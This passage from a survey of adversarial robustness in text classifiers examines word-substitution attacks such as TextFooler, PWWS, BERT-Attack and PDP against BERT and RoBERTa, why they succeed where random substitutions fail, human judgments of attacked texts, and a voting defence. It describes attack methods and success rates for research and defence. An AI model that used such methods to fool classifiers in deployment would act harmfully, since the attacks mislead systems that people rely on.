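For images, the gap between random and chosen changes can be described as a difference in distance. An image with $d$ pixel values is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, and a decision boundary separates points with different labels. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) compared the distance to this boundary in the most harmful direction and in a random direction.

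Suppose the boundary is flat and the nearest point on it lies at a distance $\rho$ from the image. An attacker moves straight towards that point and needs a change of size $\rho$. A random direction points mostly along the boundary. The squares of a unit vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$, and only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of a random step goes towards or away from the boundary. To cover the distance $\rho$, random noise therefore needs a size of about

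$$\sqrt{d}\,\rho$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so to cross the decision boundary, random noise must be about 55 times larger than the worst-case change. The factor varies a good deal between random directions because some run almost parallel to the boundary.

Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can choose the best combination of $m$ random directions. This attacker needs a change of about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times $\rho$. If the attacker controls 1% of the dimensions, the factor is 10, whatever the size of the image. Even a little choice therefore lets an attacker succeed with a much smaller change than a random one would have to be.

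Real networks have curved boundaries, and the theorem covers them only if the curvature is small. For a single random direction, a ball must fit on either side of the boundary, touching it at any point without crossing it. The ball's radius must be at least $5d$ times the distance from the image to the boundary, which is more than 15,000 times for CIFAR-10. Fawzi and colleagues nevertheless found that their estimates closely fitted several image networks. The boundaries may be flat enough near ordinary photographs, or the condition may be stricter than necessary. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), shows that a network's boundary near one image can be highly curved or almost flat, depending on the directions along which it is sliced. In a slice along two random directions, the boundary is far from the image.

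#### From a failure rate to a distance

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a failure rate, which makes their result easier to compare with PR. They add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. If the boundary is flat and a share $\mu$ of the noisy images is misclassified, the nearest error lies at a distance of

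$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the original image. This distance doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but a typical noisy image lies farther from the original when there are more of them. In three dimensions, it is about 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, it is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error. A network that withstands 99% of large random changes can therefore fail on a much smaller, deliberately chosen one, even with the simplest possible boundary.

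Ford and colleagues found that most test images in several networks were close to this prediction, though individual cases were less exact. For one CIFAR-10 image, a flat boundary would put the nearest error at a distance of 0.081, and a targeted attack found one at 0.159. For a photograph of a panda, the predicted distance was 0.246. A targeted attack found an error at 0.189, but an attack that accepted any wrong label found one at 0.024. The network that departed most from the prediction had been trained on adversarial examples in earlier work, and its errors were farther away.

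Huang and colleagues' 2021 paper on images describes a related effect of high dimensions. The largest error-free ball around an image can be small even when the network is mostly right across a much larger region. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball with 90% of another's radius has less than $10^{-140}$ of its volume. Random draws from the larger ball practically never land in the smaller one, so they provide almost no information about errors close to the original image.

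#### Where text differs

The geometric argument explains why random changes are inefficient, but several parts of it do not apply to text. An attacker can change an image by as little as the pixel format allows, whereas the smallest substitution in a text replaces a whole word. If each position allows only five synonyms, there may be no allowed text in the most harmful direction. Yang and colleagues point out that a classifier can fail on word vectors that match no real word and still be robust on every actual text.

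Random substitutions also aren't spread evenly across all directions. They change only the replaceable positions, and some words affect the label far more than others. A random substitution that replaces the one decisive adjective can do as much harm as an attack.

Errors can also be more isolated in text than in images. Huang and colleagues prove that every clearly misclassified image has a small region of other misclassified images around it, provided the network's scores change continuously with the pixels, as they do in nearly all networks. A misclassified text may have no misclassified neighbours. In the failing film review, replacing "daft" with "foolish" restores the correct label.

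The square-root relation also holds in the additive model, but for numbers of words instead of distances. An attacker needs about three substitutions to reach the margin of 4, while a typical random shift would reach it only after 25 random substitutions, more than the sentence has words to replace.

### The distance from an average variant to a failure

The additive model makes strong assumptions about how a classifier scores words, but a result from probability theory called concentration of measure doesn't need them. If failures make up a given share of a space of independent choices, a typical point in the space can't be very far from a failure, however the failures are arranged.

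Suppose that each of $n$ positions in a text independently receives a random word from its own list, which includes the original word, so any number of words can change. Let $s$ be the share of these variants that the classifier gets wrong. For any variant, let $D$ be the smallest number of words that must change to reach a variant the classifier gets wrong. Changing one word changes $D$ by at most 1.

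McDiarmid's inequality applies to quantities like $D$, which depend on $n$ independent choices and change by at most 1 when one choice changes. If the mean of $D$ is $a$, then the probability that $D$ falls at least $b$ below the mean satisfies

$$\Pr(D \le a-b) \le e^{-2b^2/n}$$

The failing variants are exactly those with $D = 0$, so set $b = a$. The left-hand side is then $s$, and solving for the mean distance gives

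$$s \le e^{-2a^2/n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \le \sqrt{\frac{n\ln(1/s)}{2}}$$

For a review with 215 replaceable words and a failure share of 1%, the average variant is at most about 22 words from a failure. The bound rises slowly as failures become rarer:

| Share of failures | Bound for 215 words | Bound for 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.7 | 4.8 |
| 1% | 22.2 | 6.8 |
| 0.1% | 27.3 | 8.3 |
| One in a million | 38.5 | 11.8 |

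Making failures ten thousand times rarer, from one in a hundred to one in a million, raises the bound for the long review only from 22 to 39 words. The bound is less informative for a 20-word sentence, because seven words are a third of the text.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, use concentration to show that any classifier with a fixed error rate is vulnerable when its inputs have $n$ independent coordinates. An attacker can cause an error on almost every input by changing a number of coordinates proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. A second inequality in their paper, due to Talagrand, bounds the distance to a failure for nearly all variants instead of the average distance. In the example with 215 words and 1% failures, it implies that at least 99% of variants are within 45 substitutions of a failure. The words in a real review are not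 independent, but random substitutions are, because the experimenter draws each one independently.

#### What the bound leaves open

The bound of 22 words is nearly five times the 4.5 that PDP needed, but it concerns an average variant, while PDP starts from the original review. If each position can hold the original word or any of five synonyms, an average variant differs from the original in five-sixths of its words, or about 179 of 215, so the original is highly unusual among the possible texts.

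Suppose a contrived classifier labels a review correctly unless at least 192 words have been replaced. It would fail on about 1% of the variants, and an average variant would be about 13 substitutions from a failure, well within the bound. But an attacker who starts from the original review would need 192 substitutions to make the classifier fail.

In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, PR covers only variants within the 25% limit on substitutions, and the contrived classifier has no failures there. The limit also means that substitutions are no longer independent, because each one uses up part of the allowance. Concentration therefore doesn't predict the experimental finding that a model with a PR of 0.99 has an adversarial example near the original text.

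Ford and colleagues face the same restriction with images. A theorem about normal distributions guarantees that at least half of all noisy images lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. The distance for the original image follows only if the boundary is roughly flat, so they had to test that case separately.

#### From existence to search

Concentration of measure implies that failures exist nearby but doesn't provide a way to find them. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) gives an efficient method for finding them in spaces of independent choices. In *Computational Concentration of Measure*, Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) extend this to much rarer failures and match the distances the theory guarantees, up to a constant factor.

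The algorithm uses only whether a text fails, not the model's scores. It goes through the positions in order, measures how much each word affects the chance that the text fails given the words already fixed, and changes the word if the effect is large enough. The running time grows as a power of $n$ and of $1/s$, so the guarantee is of little use when failures are extremely rare. Random draws can also find a failure in about $1/s$ tries, but it may be far from the starting text, whereas the algorithm finds one nearby.

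Etesami and colleagues also prove that a program may need a number of queries that grows exponentially with $n$ if it fixes them all in advance instead of using earlier results to choose later ones. The same is true if it tests only texts close to the starting point. TextFooler and PDP stay close to the original but still succeed on most texts. They have two advantages that the proof rules out. They use scores as well as labels, and a trained classifier's failures need not be arranged in the way that makes them hardest to find.

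If some failures exist, or if substitutions shift the margin at all, a search should find errors that random changes mostly miss. These arguments assume such failures or shifts without explaining why replacing "weak" with "thin" should change a trained network's score. The concentration bound starts from a share $s$ greater than zero, and the additive model starts from substitutions with a standard deviation of 0.8. Both numbers would be zero for a classifier that treated true synonyms as equivalent, so a search would find no errors.

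## Where the failures come from

RoBERTa, a network closely related to BERT, labeled the sentence "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. After an attack called PWWS replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", RoBERTa labeled it negative with 56.3% confidence. The example comes from *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020), which studies how common the words in adversarial examples are.

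The error has at least four possible explanations. RoBERTa may have made an ordinary mistake, as every classifier does on some sentences. It may not have learned the new words properly because they are rare. Its label may have depended almost entirely on "smart" and "sweet", so swapping other words would have changed nothing. Or the sentence may no longer be praise, because "impertinent" is a synonym for "smart" only when "smart" means "cheeky".

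More than one of these explanations can be true of the same text, but they affect how reassuring a high PR is. If the failures are ordinary mistakes, PR works like a local version of accuracy. If the label depends on two words, PR may be high because the model ignores the rest of the sentence.

### Ordinary mistakes

Yang and colleagues argue that the adversarial examples in a perturbation space are the same sort of error as those a model makes on a test set. In their account, the writer has something to express at each position $p$, represented by a hidden variable $z_p$, which determines the probability $\Pr(w_p \mid z_p)$ of each word that could express it. They therefore compare choosing a synonym to rolling a die. Any text in the perturbation space could have come from the same hidden variables, so they count all of these texts as natural data.

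Researchers often picture natural data as a thin surface, or manifold, inside the larger space of possible inputs. Stutz, Hein and Schiele argued in 2019 that an adversarial example on this surface is a generalization error, a mistake on new data of the kind the model trained on. Yang and colleagues apply this idea to word substitution. In their introduction, they say only that some adversarial examples may be such errors, but after presenting their results they describe the ones that attacks find as "essentially on-manifold generalization errors".

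This account is appealing because it needs no special weakness in the network. BERT mislabels about 10% of the MR test sentences. If the 51.6 million variants of a sentence are all ordinary sentences, we should expect BERT to mislabel some of them, and an error rate of 1% would produce 516,000 failures. The account also fits the ranking of the two models, since on all three datasets BERT is more accurate than the BiLSTM and weakly robust around more texts. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that the large version of RoBERTa withstood eight kinds of change better than the base version. It suggests that the large version's better performance on ordinary data may be part of the reason.

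#### Are all synonyms equally natural?

Writers strongly favor some words in a synonym list over others, at least when the list comes from WordNet. Mozes and colleagues replaced random words in IMDB reviews with random WordNet synonyms and looked up how often each word occurred in the training data. The natural logarithm of the frequency averaged 7.6 for the original words and 3.4 for the synonyms, which means that the typical synonym was about 67 times rarer than the word it replaced. Even among synonyms that did occur in the training data, the typical one was about 25 times rarer. Yang and colleagues used shorter lists from HowNet, whose words may be closer to each other in frequency.

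Word choice also depends on neighbouring words. People write "strong tea" and "powerful computers", so a program that picks each word independently will produce combinations that hardly anyone would write, such as "powerful tea", even when each word is common.

A weaker version of the account survives this criticism, because people do sometimes write rare words and odd combinations, and mistakes on unlikely sentences still count. But in this version PR no longer gives the chance that a writer will run into a mistake, and Yang and colleagues need it to do so to explain why BERT copes well in practice.

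#### Fewer failures without fewer mistakes

If the failures are ordinary mistakes, training that removes most of them should also reduce errors on unaltered texts. The other explanations don't imply this. Hauser and colleagues added extra copies of each text to BERT's training data, replacing the words that mattered most to the model with words of roughly similar meaning. TextFooler's success rate fell from 84.99% to 52.37% on AG News, a collection of news articles, and from 90.47% to 29.79% on Yelp reviews. Accuracy on unaltered texts hardly changed, going from 94.57% to 94.82% on AG News and from 97.31% to 97.10% on Yelp.

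TextFooler lost two thirds of its successes on Yelp, but BERT made no fewer mistakes on ordinary reviews. This counts against the account, though not decisively, because BERT was already wrong on fewer than 3% of the reviews. If some of those are mislabeled, its accuracy had little room to improve.

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) also found that accuracy and stability did not go together in tests on images of bowel tissue. However, a blurred image may be very different from the network's training data, so the network's errors on it need not be ordinary mistakes in Yang and colleagues' sense.

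### Unusual words and unusual texts

Another possible cause of the failures is that altered texts differ from anything in the training data. Mozes and colleagues found that attacks replace words with much rarer ones. They compared two attacks, PWWS and a genetic search, with two simpler methods that choose positions at random. All four targeted RoBERTa, whose accuracy on unaltered text was 93.4% on IMDB and 94.9% on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. The ratios in the table come from the differences in average log frequency.

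| Method | IMDB: how many times rarer the new words were | IMDB: accuracy afterwards | SST-2: how many times rarer the new words were | SST-2: accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms at random positions | 67 | 87.3% | 27 | 87.2% |
| Most harmful synonyms at random positions | 55 | 41.5% | 27 | 68.9% |
| Genetic search | 16 | 47.7% | 12 | 40.8% |
| PWWS | 12 | 41.0% | 7 | 57.4% |

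The attacks chose rarer words than the originals, but synonyms drawn at random from WordNet were even rarer on average and did by far the least damage. Much of the drop in frequency therefore seems to come from the synonym lists and not from the search.

Replacing words at random positions with their most harmful synonyms, instead of any synonyms, cut RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB from 87.3% to 41.5%, even though the new words were about as rare in both cases. Rarity alone can't explain a difference of this size, but the two methods may have changed different numbers of words, which would affect the accuracies.

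Huang and colleagues correctly cite the same paper as showing that adversarial examples usually combine less frequent synonyms, but most random variants do too.

#### Undoing rare words

Mozes and colleagues built a detector that gives the rare-word explanation some support. It replaces each rare word in a text with the most common word of similar meaning and flags the text if the model's confidence in its original label then drops sharply. On reviews that PWWS had altered, these replacements raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 41.0% to 75.4%. But the most common word in a list of synonyms is often the one the attacker removed. In the sentence about the romantic comedy, the detector put back both "smart" and "sweet". The detector may work largely by reversing the attack, in which case its success doesn't show that rarity caused the error.

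A more direct test would limit an attack to synonyms as common as the words they replace. Mozes and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, and the restriction weakened the attacks considerably. But it also left fewer synonyms to choose from, which would weaken any attack. Comparing these attacks with ones that lost the same number of synonyms at random would separate the two effects.

Models can fail even when the substituted words aren't rare. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) compares four automated attacks with examples written by people. Both the attacks and the people used substitutes that were, on average, rarer than the original words, but the drop in frequency was smallest in the human examples, whether or not the examples fooled the model.

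BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to suggest words that fit the context, also succeeds with common words. In the experiments by Hauser and colleagues on Yelp, the words it removed occurred a median of 4,521 times in the training data, and the words it inserted occurred a median of 3,398 times. The median for TextFooler's inserted words was only 19, yet BERT-Attack had a slightly higher success rate, 93.47% compared with 90.47%. However, people judged BERT-Attack's substitutes to be much worse matches in meaning for the original words than TextFooler's.

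#### Texts outside the natural region

A text made of common words may still be unusual as a whole. Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, measured this using the vector with which a network such as BERT represents a complete text. They trained a second network to generate vectors like those of natural texts. For a text with vector $t$, they looked for the closest vector $\hat{t}$ among a limited number of generated ones and used the distance

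$$d(t) = \|t - \hat{t}\|_2$$

as a measure of how far the text lies from the region of natural texts.

One study compared three versions of IMDB reviews: the originals, versions altered by BERT-Attack, and versions with the same proportion of words replaced by random synonyms. The distances for the random versions were almost identical to those for the originals, while the attacked versions were clearly farther away in all three networks tested (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet). This is the best evidence for the unusual-text explanation because it matches the pattern of weak robustness, in which models fail on crafted changes but survive most random ones.

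This evidence may be partly circular, though. The classifier computes its label from this same vector, so an attack can only succeed by moving the vector. A typical attack stops as soon as the label changes, which would tend to leave the vector between the positive and negative reviews, where there are few natural texts. The vector's unusual position would then be a result of the attack's success, not its cause. Measuring how far random variants that fool the model are from the natural region would help to settle this. If they were as far away as the attacked texts, the distance would be a sign of failure in general.

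The comparison also changes the search and the source of the words at the same time. BERT-Attack takes its words from a language model's predictions, while the random versions use synonyms. Some of the extra distance could therefore come from the source of the words rather than the search.

Nguyen and Luu used the same idea as a defence, replacing each text's vector with the closest generated one before classification. BERT's accuracy on IMDB under BERT-Attack rose from 1.0% to 33.7%, while its accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at about 92%. If unusual vectors were the only cause of failures and the correction were perfect, accuracy under attack should have returned to about 92%.

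#### Two companion papers that disagree

The two companion papers on weak robustness disagree about whether attacked texts are unusual. Yang and colleagues treat every variant as part of the natural data. The defence by Huang and colleagues starts by replacing some words with more frequent ones, partly to bring the input closer to the training data, an aim that makes sense only if attacked texts have moved away from it. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) similarly describes defences based on random changes as ways of moving adversarial examples back to the region of normal text.

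The two positions are compatible if "natural" can mean either possible or typical. Somebody could write a sentence with three rare synonyms swapped in, but that sentence is much less likely than the original. Yang and colleagues would then be right that the failures are possible sentences, and Huang and colleagues would be right that replacing the rare words makes the input more typical.

If the unusual-text explanation is right, a model should do better when someone rewrites an unusual text in standard language. In the 2026 Brittlebench results, Llama 3.1-8B made small gains when GPT-4o paraphrased the questions, which fits this prediction. But the paraphrases didn't help most of the stronger models, and the original questions were hardly unusual, so this is only weak support.

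### A few decisive words

Perhaps most words in a text don't matter to the classifier. Suppose that its label for a 20-word sentence changes only if two particular words both change. A random variant with five substitutions includes both of them with probability

$$\frac{5}{20} \times \frac{4}{19} \approx 5.3\%$$

If only one of the five synonyms at each position does any damage, the probability falls to about 0.2% and PR rises to about 0.998. But an attacker who knows which words matter needs only two substitutions.

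Models survive random substitutions only partly because the substitutions miss the important words. With a limit of 25%, a variant with the maximum number of substitutions changes any given replaceable word at least a quarter of the time. If the label depended on one such word and every synonym for it caused an error, PR could be no higher than about 0.75. For PR to exceed 0.9, at most one of the word's five synonyms could cause an error. Since most of the measured scores are above 0.9, random substitutions must often hit important words without changing the label.

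#### Typos in important words

Chen and colleagues tested how much the position of typos matters by adding them to 1,000 SST-2 sentences. One version of the test put typos in words chosen without information from the model. The other put them in the words that most affected the model's confidence, which the researchers found by hiding each word in turn. They made at least 100 variants of each sentence at each level of change, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for the base version of RoBERTa, which labeled 95.3% of the unaltered sentences correctly.

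| Level of change | Share of variants labeled correctly, any words | Share of variants labeled correctly, important words | Sentences with no failure, any words | Sentences with no failure, important words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90.1% | 71.7% | 35.5% | 66.3% |
| 0.1 | 84.5% | 60.0% | 13.5% | 45.0% |
| 0.2 | 73.5% | 54.6% | 2.1% | 29.7% |

At the lowest level, typos in important words reduced RoBERTa's accuracy by 23.6 points, more than four times the 5.2-point drop from typos in any words. This supports the decisive-word explanation, because the two versions differ in where the typos go.

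But RoBERTa labeled every variant of a sentence correctly more often when the typos fell only in important words (66.3% of sentences) than when they could fall anywhere (35.5%). Chen and colleagues think this is because limiting the typos to a few words leaves fewer variants to try. Many sentences must therefore have failures that don't depend on damaging the highest-ranked words, so a strict version of the explanation, in which nothing else in the sentence can change the label, is wrong.

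The choice of replacement can matter as much as the choice of position. On IMDB, Mozes and colleagues lowered RoBERTa's accuracy to 41.5% by inserting the most harmful synonyms at random positions, and to 41.0% with PWWS, which also ranks the positions. Ranking helped more on the shorter SST-2 sentences, where accuracy was 68.9% with random positions and 57.4% with PWWS. A 2026 study by Chan and colleagues, which compared crafted and random tokens at identical positions, also suggests that the choice of replacement matters, though it measured language models' predictions rather than a classifier's labels.

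#### Words that point to a class

Hauser and colleagues treated a word as most typical of the class in which it makes up the largest share of all words. Of the words that TextFooler removed from AG News articles, 67% were most typical of the article's correct class. Of the words it inserted, 25% were, as expected for words that favour none of the four classes. On Yelp, which has two classes, the share fell from 73% of removed words to 45% of inserted words. For words inserted by PWWS, the share was only 16% on AG News and 34% on Yelp. PWWS therefore replaced many words that supported the correct label with words that supported a wrong one.

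Hauser and colleagues remark that nobody would be surprised if such substitutions fooled a bag-of-words model, which uses only the words in a text and ignores their order. Such a model has to give "a good cast in a bad film" and "a bad cast in a good film" the same label because they contain the same words.

A bag-of-words model could still have a very high PR. If its label depended mostly on "good" and "bad", swapping "film" for "movie" or "cast" for "actors" would make no difference. The model would be stable because it ignored most of the sentence, and its stability would not show whether it had understood the rest. In the extreme case, a program that labels every review positive is strongly robust around every positive review, since no change of wording can affect its answer. If the published shares cover only texts that the model classified correctly, as seems likely, this program would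 get a perfect score.

If this explanation is right, a classifier should usually keep its label when the words of a text are shuffled, provided the decisive words are still there. None of the other explanations implies this. A label that survived shuffling would suggest that a high PR reflects insensitivity. BERT and RoBERTa take word order as an input, so they could use it, but they don't have to learn to if a few words are enough to predict most labels.

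Chen and colleagues have some evidence that RoBERTa isn't a pure bag-of-words model. They report that the base version often failed when they changed a sentence's grammatical structure. But their example of such a change also replaces "smart" with "witty" and drops "playful", so the errors might come from the changes in wording.

#### Leaving words out

Hauser and colleagues replaced random words in texts with a blank marker and measured how often BERT still gave the correct label.

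| Words blanked out | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.62% | 95.19% |
| 10% | 92.14% | 93.98% |
| 20% | 87.30% | 90.53% |
| 30% | 76.25% | 86.91% |

On complete texts, BERT was right about 95% of the time on AG News and 97% on Yelp. Blanking out a tenth of the words lowered its accuracy by only about three points. BERT can't have kept its label by recognising synonyms, because the blanks didn't contain any. The scores on blanked texts may be somewhat inflated, since Hauser and colleagues used blanking as a baseline for a method that combines eight altered copies of each text, and they may have treated the blanked texts the same way.

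Because BERT can do without some words, a label that stays the same under random swaps is weak evidence that a model treats synonyms as equivalent. The model may keep its label even when the new word means something else. This isn't necessarily a fault. Reviewers tend to repeat their verdict, and a person could probably also tell whether most of these reviews were favourable without those words.

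### Attacks that change the meaning

A classifier hasn't failed if the original label no longer fits the altered text. Chen and colleagues give an example in which BERT-Attack changed "I love the way" to "I hate the way" at the start of a favourable comment, so a model that changed its label from positive to negative would be correct.

Jin and colleagues say that TextFooler preserves meaning and grammar. Later work has challenged this claim for TextFooler and similar attacks, starting with the synonym lists the attacks use.

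#### Synonyms for the wrong sense

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked whether the substituted words were synonyms of the originals. In "I highly recommend it", the verb means to express a good opinion. WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym for that sense, and "urge" and "advocate" for another sense, to push for something. An attack that doesn't distinguish between the senses may replace "recommend" with "urge" and produce "I highly urge it".

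Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 word substitutions that the PWWS attack made in 4,140 adversarial examples from AG News. About 20% matched the sense of the original word, while 75% matched a different sense of it. Most of the rest were different forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb. A program identified the senses, and its errors could shift these figures, but probably not enough for most of the substitutions to match the original sense.

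Lists based on word embeddings or language models contained even fewer synonyms. Of the 30 nearest words in the embeddings that TextFooler uses, on average only 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong sense. These counts rely on WordNet, which is a strict standard because two words can be interchangeable in a sentence without sharing an entry. Still, Chiang and Lee describe most of the remaining candidates as unrelated to the original word.

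#### What people think of the altered texts

Hauser and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether individual word substitutions preserved the meaning of a text. They tested 100 substitutions from each of four attacks, showing each in an 11-word fragment alongside the original. Ten people rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that the meaning was preserved. The average rating reached "somewhat agree" for 24% of TextFooler's substitutions, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of those by BAE, another attack based on a language model.

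The estimate that 96% to 99% of attacks are invalid comes from combining these ratings. Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every substitution in it is valid, and they treat the substitutions as independent. If a share $v$ of the substitutions is valid and $p(i)$ is the share of attacks that change $i$ words, the share of valid attacks is

$$\sum_i p(i)\,v^i$$

With $v = 0.24$, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. For two words the chance is 5.8%, and for three it is 1.4%. Averaged over the number of words that TextFooler's successful attacks actually change, the chance is about 4%.

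The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If good substitutions tend to occur together in the same texts, more attacks are valid than the formula implies. In the extreme case, where all the substitutions are good in 24% of the texts and bad in the rest, 24% of the attacks would be valid. Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because people are less willing to accept a sentence with several changes than each change by itself.

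Their standard is also stricter than the definition of a perturbation, which only requires that the correct label stay the same. A negative film review can lose some of its meaning without becoming favourable. In the labelling test by Jin and colleagues, 92% of the altered film reviews kept their label. Hauser and colleagues object that people who compare two long texts may not notice a few changed words. This criticism is fair for questions about similarity but less so for questions about the label, because a reader who still takes the altered review as negative has confirmed its label.

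Chen and colleagues asked annotators to judge complete adversarial examples. The annotators judged 25.5% of the examples valid for an attack that uses a language model, 20.0% for one that uses synonyms and 31.5% for one that uses typos. Yang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues also used the synonym attack, SemPSO, but limited it to the five closest synonyms for each word.

The largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), surveyed 378 people on more than 3,000 original and altered texts from three datasets and nine attacks. It distinguishes validity (people see the same relevant meaning in both versions) from naturalness (people believe a person wrote the text). Participants recognised 60.3% of the adversarial examples as altered by a computer and identified 52.38% of the changed words. Both figures concern naturalness, so they also support the view that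 attacked texts are unusual, though a text that looks odd may still keep its label.

#### Stricter limits on the attacker

If changed meanings explain the successes, attacks should fail when they can use only close substitutes. Hauser and colleagues tested this with TextFooler, which limits how far a substitution may change the meaning of the text. It compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original, so the text can drift further from the original at every step. Hauser and colleagues first changed it to compare each version with the original, which lowered the success rate from 84.99% to 24.95% on AG News and from 90.47% to 49.22% on Yelp. Stricter thresholds for word and sentence similarity lowered the rates further, to 7.51% and 11.09%.

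The share of articles with a valid adversarial example may be higher than 7.51%, because the similarity scores are imperfect and strict thresholds exclude some substitutions that people accept. Strict thresholds also give the attacker fewer options, which would lower the success rate even if every substitution were valid. A cleaner test would compare close and loose synonym lists of the same length.

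#### How much of the gap could disappear

PDP fooled BERT on 89.9% of the IMDB reviews it attacked. Nobody in these studies rated PDP's altered reviews, but the ratings of other attacks give a rough idea of how much of the 89.9% could come from invalid texts.

| Standard for a valid attack | Share of attacks that meet it | PDP's success rate if the same share applied |
|---|---|---|
| People give the same label (Jin and colleagues, film reviews) | 92% | 82.7% |
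| Annotators judge the whole text valid (Chen and colleagues, SemPSO) | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| Every substitution preserves the meaning (Hauser and colleagues, TextFooler) | about 4% | 3.6% |

The published scores for BERT on IMDB imply that random variants fail at most 14% of the time on average, and probably much less often. Almost the whole gap between attacks and random changes remains if an altered text only has to keep its correct label, but the gap could vanish if every substitution has to preserve the meaning. The corrected rates are all low estimates, because when an attack produces an invalid text, a search restricted to valid ones might still have found a failure. PDP also changed only 4.5 words per review on average, so it had fewer chances to spoil the meaning than an attack that changes more.

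The same standard has to apply to the random variants, which come from the same synonym lists. If each random substitution had a 24% chance of preserving the meaning, about one in 1,250 variants with five substitutions would preserve it, and practically none with 53 would. Random substitutions may do better than that, because attacks tend to use less similar words. In Tran's 2026 tests of non-crafted changes, a language model rated the meaning as unchanged for 74% of the word-level ones. That is a much higher share than Chen and colleagues found for attacks, but the two studies used different judges and different texts.

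Poor synonym lists alone can't explain the gap between the model's failures on attacked and random variants. The lists give the attacker a few words that change the correct label, while most random draws change the meaning in ways that matter less to the label. Researchers could measure how much of the gap remains by having people label attacked and random variants from the same lists, then counting the model's errors only on texts that kept their original label.

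## Using weak robustness to defend a model

An adversarial example often depends on a particular combination of substitutions, so changing a few more words at random may restore the correct label. Huang and colleagues built a defence on this idea. Their program first replaces some words in the input text with more common synonyms. It then makes 256 random variants of the result, runs the classifier on each and returns the most frequent label. The defence doesn't change the classifier, so it can work with any network that is weakly robust around most texts.

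### Replacing rare words

Attacks tend to insert words that are rarer than the originals, and the first step tries to undo this. At each replaceable position, the program gives every allowed word $w$ a score based on the training data. $P_1(w)$ is the word's share of all occurrences of the allowed words. $P_2(w)$ is the same share, counting only occurrences directly before the word that comes next in the text. The score combines the two:

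$$P_{12}(w) = (1-\lambda)P_1(w) + \lambda P_2(w)$$

If $w$ is the word in the text and $w^*$ is the allowed word with the highest score, the program replaces $w$ by $w^*$ with probability $P_{12}(w^*) - P_{12}(w)$.

Suppose an attacker has changed "silly ending" to "daft ending". In the training data, "silly", "foolish" and "daft" make up 70%, 25% and 5% of the occurrences of these three words, and 80%, 10% and 10% of those that come before "ending". With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value Huang and colleagues used, the scores are 0.75, 0.175 and 0.075. The program therefore changes "daft" back to "silly" with probability 0.675. It would never change "silly", which already has the highest score, but it would be just as likely to change "daft" if a reviewer had really written it.

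Giving more weight to two-word frequencies raised accuracy on unaltered texts but lowered it under attack. The randomness in this step also makes an attack harder, because an attacker who changes one word at a time relies on the model's responses, which now vary between runs.

### How many votes are enough

Suppose each of $N$ votes is correct with probability PR, independently of the others, and let $K$ be the number of correct votes. The correct label can lose only if $K$ is at most $N/2$, which means that the share of correct votes falls at least $PR - \tfrac{1}{2}$ below its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of this:

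$$\Pr\left(K \le \tfrac{N}{2}\right) \le e^{-2N(PR-1/2)^2} = e^{-N(2PR-1)^2/2}$$

The right-hand side is below a chosen error rate $\varepsilon$ when

$$N > \frac{2\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{(2PR-1)^2}$$

For an error rate of 0.00001, the numerator is about 23.03. At a PR of 2/3 the denominator is 1/9, so the vote needs 208 variants. The number grows without limit as PR approaches one half:

| PR | Votes needed for an error rate below 0.00001 |
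|---|---|
| 0.9 | 36 |
| 2/3 | 208 |
| 0.6 | 576 |
| 0.55 | 2,303 |
| 0.51 | 57,565 |

When there are two labels and PR is below one half, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. The defence can therefore turn a correct answer into a wrong one if the classifier is right about the original text but wrong about most of its variants.

Huang and colleagues also describe a stricter vote, which returns no answer unless one label receives at least half the votes. They expect it to reject texts around which the classifier isn't weakly robust. But with only two labels, as on MR and IMDB, one always receives at least half, so the stricter vote would never reject a film review from either dataset. Their experiments used the ordinary vote.

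### Results against two attacks

Huang and colleagues attacked 200 texts from each dataset and measured clean accuracy on the test set. Each cell gives the figure without the defence, then with it.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | TextFooler success | SemPSO success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | BiLSTM | 82.47% → 81.16% | 69.70% → 14.65% | 81.82% → 25.79% |
| MR | BERT | 89.60% → 87.72% | 48.35% → 8.89% | 73.63% → 10.87% |
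| IMDB | BiLSTM | 89.94% → 89.30% | 86.24% → 3.70% | 99.45% → 9.89% |
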